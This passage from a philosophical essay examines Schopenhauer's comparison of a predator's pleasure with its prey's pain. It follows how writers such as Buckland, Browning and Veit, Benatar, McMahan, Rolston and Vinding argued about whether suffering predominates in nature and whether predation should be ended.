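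The correction does not refute Horta, who counted deaths without using the model. But what remains of the model complicates his argument. If suffering uses up an animal's resources, natural selection should favor making failure less painful in species where nearly everyone fails, so we can't multiply the number of dead larvae by a fixed amount of pain. Nobody knows how much less painful failure would be. The model also assumes that only animals that fail suffer and only those that succeed feel enjoyment, but a deer that wolves eat at the age of three has had plenty of both.

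*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that readers who trusted Ng's first result too much should not do the same with the correction, because we can learn little from such models about happiness and suffering in nature either way. That seems right, since until someone can measure how much of an animal's resources feelings use, the answer depends on the function the modeller chooses.

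### The case for pleasure

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, argued that net welfare in nature may well be positive. They accepted that wild animals suffer a great deal, but thought that writers such as Horta had listed the harms carefully and hardly looked for the pleasures. Feelings move animals to act, and they often come in pairs. Being cold feels bad, for example, and curling up in a den afterwards feels good. Animals also play, court, explore and rear their young. Singing in birds is linked to the release of natural opioids, which suggests that they enjoy it. Browning and Veit added that simply being alive might feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys existing has a motive to stay alive.

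They also doubted that prey animals live in constant fear. Prey do avoid places where predators hunt, and they breed less when predators are around. But an animal can be cautious without feeling afraid, and chronic stress damages the body, so natural selection should limit it.

Browning and Veit acknowledged that some of this is speculative. An animal that never finds a den feels the cold but never the comfort of shelter, and mild, constant discontent might keep an animal alive just as well as mild joy. Still, their list usefully corrects the comparison, which includes only one pleasure, that of the animal that eats.

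Against the early-mortality argument, Browning and Veit argued that most animals could have bad lives without most experience being bad, because the survivors live so much longer. They reworked Horta's cod example, in which two million eggs produce an expected 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days, while two survivors live for 16 years each. Even with the intensity of dying set at 100 and the pleasantness of adult life at 0.1, they reported more than eight times as much pleasure as suffering.

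Their own figures give about five. A more serious mistake is to compare Horta's two million eggs, which come from one spawning, with the two survivors from all the eggs a female lays in her life. Total suffering and pleasure are roughly equal if she spawns five times, and suffering is about twice as great if she spawns ten times.

The intensities are no more certain. Nobody has measured them, and small changes to them reverse the answer. A ratio of 100 to 0.1 implies that being eaten alive for a minute every day would be balanced by 16 or 17 waking hours that were barely pleasant. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so the ratio should probably be steeper, which favours Horta. But if adult cod enjoy life at 1 instead of 0.1, pleasure again outweighs suffering, by about five to one, even with ten spawnings.

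Measuring pleasure and pain across nature would mean finding out which animals feel anything, how intensely and for how long, and then weighing a cod's feelings against a deer's. This research is at an early stage. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes the organisation as still developing baseline knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like. Elsewhere, the organisation notes that researchers often assume physiological markers reflect an animal's welfare, although they first need to confirm this for each marker.

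Horta had already rejected the sceptical conclusion that we can say nothing, arguing that we can make informed guesses from what we know of animals' lives. It seems fairly safe to guess that a sentient larva that starves on its second day had a bad life. A guess about the combined welfare of all larvae and adults in the sea is less safe, and the sampling premise depends on a still broader claim. Neither Schopenhauer nor anyone since has established that premise. The optimist also makes a claim about the total and has no better way to add it up.

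### Buckland's defence of carnivores

William Buckland, a clergyman and geologist at Oxford, thought that predators reduce the suffering in the world. He made this case in *Geology and Mineralogy Considered with Reference to Natural Theology* (1836), his contribution to the Bridgewater Treatises. The series was meant to show God's goodness in creation, so he had to explain why so many fossil animals were equipped to kill. He did so in a chapter titled *Aggregate of Animal Enjoyment increased, and that of Pain diminished*. Peter Mark Roget, who later compiled the thesaurus, made a similar case in another of the treatises, and the American geologist Edward Hitchcock repeated it in 1851, the year Schopenhauer published his comparison.

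Every animal has to die of something, and Buckland argued that a sudden death spares it a lingering one, because animals do not nurse their old and sick. This is a good objection to the comparison, which attributes all of the prey's pain to the predator's meal. If the deer in the earlier example would otherwise have starved over two weeks, it would have suffered for 13,440 waking minutes, and ten minutes of being eaten would have to be 1,344 times as intense to be as bad. But Buckland's phrase "momentary pain" describes the death of a boa's prey much better than that of a hyena's, and a wounded animal that escapes may suffer both the attack and a lingering death.

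He next claimed that carnivores bring a speedy death to the sick, the lame and the aged. To the extent that they do, they spare those animals some suffering. But he admitted that they also kill many animals "in youth and health". A healthy young deer might otherwise have lived for years, and killing it spares it no suffering in the near future unless food is about to run out.

Buckland argued that without carnivores, plant-eaters would multiply until they were all close to starvation. Crowding can make animals' lives worse, and Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing a population from the most its habitat can support to a better density might improve welfare. But predators do not always keep their prey at such a density, and disease and hard winters also limit numbers. Predators do not prevent early deaths either. In a stable cod population, all but about two of a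 female's offspring die before breeding, whatever kills them. Being swallowed may be better for a larva than starving, but the larva still dies within days of hatching.

The last step in Buckland's argument was that carnivores add their own enjoyment to the total. This holds only if their lives are good and their enjoyment exceeds that of the extra plant-eaters that would have lived without them. Buckland's own reasoning makes the first condition harder to meet. He thought predation was merciful because it spared animals from dying of hunger, disease or injury, which he considered the worst deaths. But few animals hunt adult lions or wolves, so many of these predators must die in those ways.

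If every step of Buckland's argument were sound, it would show that a world with carnivores is better than the same world without them. That is a serious reply to proposals to end predation, but Schopenhauer's opponent needs to show that pleasure at least balances pain in the world as it is. Buckland's support for that claim is his assertion that each animal's life is "a scene of continued feasting", which is false of a larva that starves before its first meal. His argument also depends on famine and disease being dreadful ways to die. They still kill a great many animals, so an optimist who accepts the argument has to count those deaths as part of the world's pain.

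## What later writers have concluded from the comparison

Writers can use Schopenhauer's comparison without adding up all the pleasure and pain in nature, which nobody can do. David Benatar used it to show how bad the worst pains are, and Jeff McMahan used it to introduce the question of whether we should stop animals from eating each other. Magnus Vinding offered it as evidence that suffering predominates in the world, which is the closest of the three uses to Schopenhauer's own purpose.

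### Benatar and the worst pains

The South African philosopher Benatar is the best-known defender of anti-natalism, the view that bringing new sentient beings into existence is wrong or always a harm. He argued for it at length in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He added in *The Human Predicament* (2017) that our lives are insignificant as well as miserable, as Klampfer (2024) notes in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*.

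Benatar brought up the comparison in the later book, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. He claimed that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, and asked anyone who doubts this whether they would accept an hour of the worst tortures in exchange for an hour of the most delightful pleasures. He said Schopenhauer made a similar point with his two animals.

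The two points are less alike than Benatar suggested. Being eaten alive may well be among the worst pains, but an ordinary meal is not among the best pleasures. Even if the eaten animal always suffers more than the eater enjoys, some other pleasure might still be as good as being eaten is bad. The question about torture is better evidence for Benatar's claim, because one person would feel both the pleasure and the pain. Almost everyone would refuse the offer. An article from Philosophy Press uses the same test and rightly concludes only that the best pleasures do not offset the worst pains, since people do put up with lesser pains for greater pleasures.

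That falls far short of establishing anti-natalism. Suppose that one hour of the worst pain is as bad as a thousand mildly pleasant hours are good. Someone who has 16 mildly pleasant waking hours a day would make up for that hour of pain in about two months. To reach anti-natalism, Benatar must also show that such pains are common, or that the risk of them is greater than parents may impose on a child. He pointed out that chronic pain is rampant while chronic pleasure does not exist. This helps his case, although many people live for decades without chronic pain.

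Benatar's main argument for anti-natalism is that existing has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage. For a person who exists, he argued, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would have been good even though nobody was there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure would not have been bad, because nobody would have missed it. This argument does not depend on how bad the worst pains are, so it implies that even a happy life with a single brief pain harms the person who lives it. But hardly anyone would give up having children over one brief pain, so Benatar also used the torture question and the two animals to argue that the harm is large.

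An obvious objection to Benatar's asymmetry is that if the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure should be able to be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar replies that the asymmetry explains the belief, which most of us hold, that we have a strong reason not to create miserable people but no such reason to create happy ones. A simpler explanation is that a miserable child would be there to complain, while a happy child whom nobody created would not. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On a view like Narveson's, having a happy child is neither a duty nor a harm.

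Most people also say they are glad to be alive. Benatar replied that a psychological bias towards optimism makes us overlook much of what is bad in our lives. He is probably right that people overrate their lives, but people with good lives can do this as easily as people with bad ones.

### Whether Schopenhauer was an anti-natalist

Because Benatar cites Schopenhauer so readily, many writers treat the two as allies. Janaway (2025), in *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism*, argues that Schopenhauer thought it preferable never to exist than to come into existence as a human being, but did not think we have a moral duty not to have children. Schopenhauer thought that an "ought" makes sense only where someone threatens a punishment or promises a reward, and that duties come from agreements. His one exception was parents, who must look after a child who was not there to agree, but nobody can acquire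 a duty towards a person who never exists.

Schopenhauer had two responses to suffering, and they lead to different conclusions about having children. One was compassion, which he considered the basis of all moral worth. He asked his readers to imagine people having children by rational reflection alone, without sexual desire or pleasure. He suggested that they would feel enough compassion for the coming generation to spare it the burden of existence. Janaway infers that Schopenhauer thought not having children would be morally good, but not a duty.

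His other response was denial of the will, a state in which a person stops wanting anything, including life itself. Schopenhauer called this the highest good, though he said he was using the term figuratively. Only someone who exists can reach it, and most people who do reach it get there by suffering. He therefore thought it a mistake to try to abolish the will by sterilisation or infanticide. He thought procreation had a use, because each birth joins the will to a new intellect, which may at last see what life is like and turn away from it.

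Janaway leaves it open whether Schopenhauer ranked this release above never having existed, and concludes that calling him an anti-natalist without qualification is misleading. A released person finally understands that it would have been better not to exist. If Schopenhauer did rank release higher, then, oddly, the best thing that could happen to anyone would be to exist and discover this.

Since animals cannot deny the will, only compassion could help the animal being eaten. Schopenhauer extended compassion to animals and described it as a motive to prevent suffering as well as relieve it.

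### McMahan and the reason to stop predators

McMahan (2010), a moral philosopher, quoted the comparison in the first paragraph of *The Meat Eaters*, an essay for the New York Times. He ended the essay by saying that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, provided that their loss does not cause an ecological upheaval worse than predation itself. He quoted it again at the start of a longer version, *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015). His argument is short:

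1. Suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, whatever causes it.
2. Anyone who can prevent suffering has a moral reason to do so.
3. Predation causes a vast amount of suffering.
4. Therefore anyone who can prevent predation has a moral reason to do so.

A reason is weaker than an obligation, and other considerations can outweigh it. McMahan also thought our reason to prevent suffering is generally weaker than our reason not to cause it, so he treated giving up factory-farmed meat as the first priority.

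McMahan's argument does not depend on whether pain outweighs pleasure in the world, so it does not need the sampling premise. Even if nature contained a hundred times as much pleasure as pain, we would still have a reason to stop a hyena from disembowelling a wildebeest, just as a doctor in a happy country has a reason to treat a patient in agony.

McMahan also tried to make his argument without relying on Schopenhauer's claim that the prey's pain outweighs the predator's pleasure. Even if the pleasure made up for the pain, he argued, most kills would still cause more loss than gain, because the predator gets one meal while the prey loses all the meals it would have gone on to eat. He saw no reason to think that carnivores generally enjoy their food more than herbivores do.

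This brings back the years of life that Schopenhauer left out. McMahan limited his question to prey that can have a life worth living, but a pessimist about wild animals would have to say that an early death often spares them suffering. Also, where food limits the size of a herd, other deer eat the grass that a dead deer would have eaten. The dead deer still loses its future, but the total enjoyment that deer get from grass may hardly change.

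Many philosophers have found the conclusion absurd and have counted it against any moral theory that implies it. McMahan replied that our intuitions about animals are too influenced by self-interest and prejudice to settle the matter. He added that these intuitions conflict, since people who watch a video of adult buffalo rescuing a calf from lions side with the buffalo. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, thought we should leave wild animals alone because they are generally competent to run their own lives. McMahan questioned that competence, noting that in some species only about 1 percent of those born reach adulthood.

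### Whether ending predation would backfire

The most common objection to McMahan's proposal is practical. Without carnivores, plant-eaters might multiply until they starved, as Buckland argued when he defended carnivores. McMahan accepted that this is a strong objection to almost any attempt to reduce predation now. But he expected the science of ecology to improve, and suggested that we could eventually limit herbivores' numbers with chemical sterilisation or heritable genetic changes. He also suggested that we could end predation itself by letting predatory species die out, or by altering their genes so that their descendants ate plants.

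Some choices about predators don't require new technology. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remain, and McMahan thought that losing them would probably have a negligible effect on the region's ecology. People can let the tigers die out or restore them to their old range, which would bring more terror and early death to the animals that live there. He thought this gives us a reason to let the tigers die out, unless another predator would take their place.

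On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding was killing off the wolves while the moose multiplied. Three ecologists proposed bringing in more wolves to keep the ecosystem healthy, and McMahan complained that they did not mention the suffering of the moose. But he conceded that without wolves the moose might starve, which could be worse for them. His argument therefore supports controlling moose births if that is possible, and may support bringing in wolves if it is not.

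In *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?*, a response to McMahan's first essay, Erler asked whether other deaths are gentler than death by predation, since an animal that no predator kills may spend years in decline. Erler hesitated, but thought prey would probably still be better off because they would gain several years of life.

Another reason to think so applies if we also limit births. Suppose a herd stays at a thousand deer. If the deer live three years on average, about 333 die each year, compared with about 83 if they live twelve. Each death could then involve four times as much suffering without raising the yearly total. Illness in old age would add to the suffering, but it would have to add a great deal to cancel the gain. Without birth control, the deer would starve instead of growing old, and the calculation would not apply.

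### Predation as a source of value

Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, defended predation on the grounds that ending it might destroy something valuable, even if it reduced suffering. Predators and prey have shaped each other, and the deer is fast and alert because other animals hunt it. Predation also supports animals that could not live on plants alone. Rolston did not deny that prey suffer, but he saw their suffering as part of a process that creates much of what we admire in nature.

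McMahan's view of this kind of value changed between his two essays. In 2010 he doubted that species have any value in themselves, partly because biologists draw the boundaries between them for convenience. Erler thought McMahan had dismissed the idea too quickly and that losing lions and tigers would be a real loss. Erler argued that, if we had the choice, we should turn carnivores into plant-eaters and so keep most of their beauty. By 2015 McMahan accepted that the world generally loses value when a species dies out, but he held that preventing suffering can matter more. If the last members of a species survived by eating people in some remote place, hardly anyone would think those people had to accept this for the sake of the species.

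Erler's gentle lions would not satisfy Rolston, who valued the contest itself as well as the animals it produced. In his best reply, McMahan imagined that someone moves every sentient animal from a small island to a new home where they do just as well, and that the island's ecosystem then begins to collapse. A government can pay either to return the animals and save the ecosystem or to spare thousands of patients brief but intense pain during minor surgery. McMahan thought it better to help the patients, and most people would probably agree.

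This shows that there is a limit to how much suffering a healthy ecosystem is worth. It does not show how much a whole world of evolving predators and prey is worth, but suffering also grows with the number of animals. Horta rejected the idea that natural processes are so valuable that animal suffering is trivial by comparison. That seems right, since the deer's speed is admirable but does nothing to relieve the deer that was too slow. Rolston's defence gives us a reason to hesitate before ending predation, but we still have a reason to end it.

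### Vinding and the claim that suffering predominates

Vinding, a Danish writer on ethics, defends suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering. He quoted Schopenhauer's comparison while arguing that the world contains more suffering than happiness. Unlike Benatar, he used it as evidence of how much suffering and happiness actually exist.

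Vinding started with possible experiences. He considered an offer of ten years of the greatest bliss in exchange for some period of the worst suffering there is, with a calm, neutral state as the alternative. He thought that many people would refuse outright, and that the most willing might accept a full day of the suffering. Even they would want about 3,650 days of bliss for one day of agony. This figure is Vinding's guess, not a survey result. He noted that people who accept the deal have not yet felt the suffering they are agreeing to. Most of them will not have felt the bliss either.

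Vinding argued that if suffering can be so much worse than happiness can be good, it is not far-fetched to expect that suffering also prevails in the actual world. He drew his evidence more from animals than from people. He pointed out that most wild animals die young, and that each year humans exploit and kill more than 60 billion land animals and kill more than a trillion fish. Predation alone seemed to him a compelling reason to think that suffering prevails in nature. He cited a 2014 study by Collins and Kays in which predators killed 93 percent of a population of white-footed mice, a percentage he thought was probably not unusual.

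The evidence from mice supports Schopenhauer's guess that few animals die a natural death. But the 93 percent figure counts deaths and doesn't measure how long the mice suffered or how they lived before. Suppose that being eaten is as bad as suffering can get and lasts one minute. At Vinding's rate, it would take 3,650 minutes of the greatest bliss to balance it. If a mouse's ordinary waking life is a hundredth as good as that, it would need 365,000 minutes, or about 380 days at 16 waking hours a day. Few wild mice live that long. If the predator kills the mouse in five seconds, however, the mouse would need only about a month.

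Vinding used "prevails" to mean that the suffering in the world is bad to a greater degree than the happiness is good, not that there are more moments of suffering. He assumed no objective standard for this comparison. He took "predominates" to mean roughly what individual people find plausible when they look at the matter from outside, and he acknowledged that this varies from person to person. His claim about quantity therefore includes a judgement about how much suffering matters. Someone who would accept one day of agony in exchange for ten days of bliss could agree with Vinding about what every mouse experiences and still deny that suffering predominates.

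Vinding also argued that suffering should take priority because it is urgent in a way that a lack of happiness is not. We rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but nobody would rush to give a contented person a pill that made them ecstatic. This argument would apply equally in a world where happiness far outweighed suffering, so Vinding could give up the claim that suffering predominates and keep his ethics.

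On this view, the animal being eaten has a claim to help that a well-fed predator looking for another meal lacks. A starving predator is different because it is suffering too. To favour the prey in that case, we have to judge that being eaten is worse than going hungry. We are then comparing intensities again, though only between one pain and another.

### The objection from evolution

Perhaps people refuse trades like Benatar's and Vinding's only because evolution has made them more sensitive to pain than to pleasure. Carl Shulman's explanation, given on the website Reducing Suffering, is that the worst single event for an animal is losing all its future offspring at once, while the best is gaining a chance of starting one pregnancy, or status that may help it mate. This resembles the life-dinner principle, but it compares two events in one animal's life instead of two animals. Critics of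 suffering-focused ethics infer that this difference in sensitivity is an accident of our history. Other minds could perhaps feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains, and if we knew both extremes we might give them equal weight.

This objection is a weak one against Schopenhauer. If evolution has made animals' pains more intense than their pleasures, that supports the encounter premise, which is about the animals that actually exist. The objection would weaken the premise only if evolution had distorted our judgement of pain without making pain itself worse. It is a more serious problem for Vinding, who also wanted to draw conclusions about the moral weight of happiness and about minds that may exist in the future.

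Vinding answered this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He argued that even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst suffering, it would not follow that the pleasure could make up for the suffering. If it could, it would in theory be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. He added that evolution may also bias us in the opposite direction, by attaching us so strongly to existence that we want to believe the suffering is worth it. And if intense pain helps animals compete, it may also help future minds compete.

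The point about torture is strong against anyone who thinks that enough pleasure can justify any suffering. But our horror at such a case may come from the way the victim is used, whatever others gain from it. Most of us would also refuse to torture one person to spare a great many others a mild headache, where the choice is only between different amounts of suffering. The point about bias is fair, but if evolution distorts our judgement in both directions, we cannot infer from this which view is correct.

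In the reply, Vinding also took a harder line on happiness than in his 2020 book. He wrote in the book that his case did not depend on denying that the good things in life are great in themselves, although he explored in one chapter the idea that happiness is only the absence of suffering. In the reply, he found it plausible that no experience is better than a completely undisturbed one. This is close to Schopenhauer's negativity thesis, and the evidence that animals enjoy the taste of food apart from the relief of hunger counts against both. Vinding's view would also make the 3,650-to-1 trade pointless, because ten years of bliss would be no better than ten years of calm. Even a little suffering would then outweigh any amount of happiness, so there would be no need to compare the two animals.
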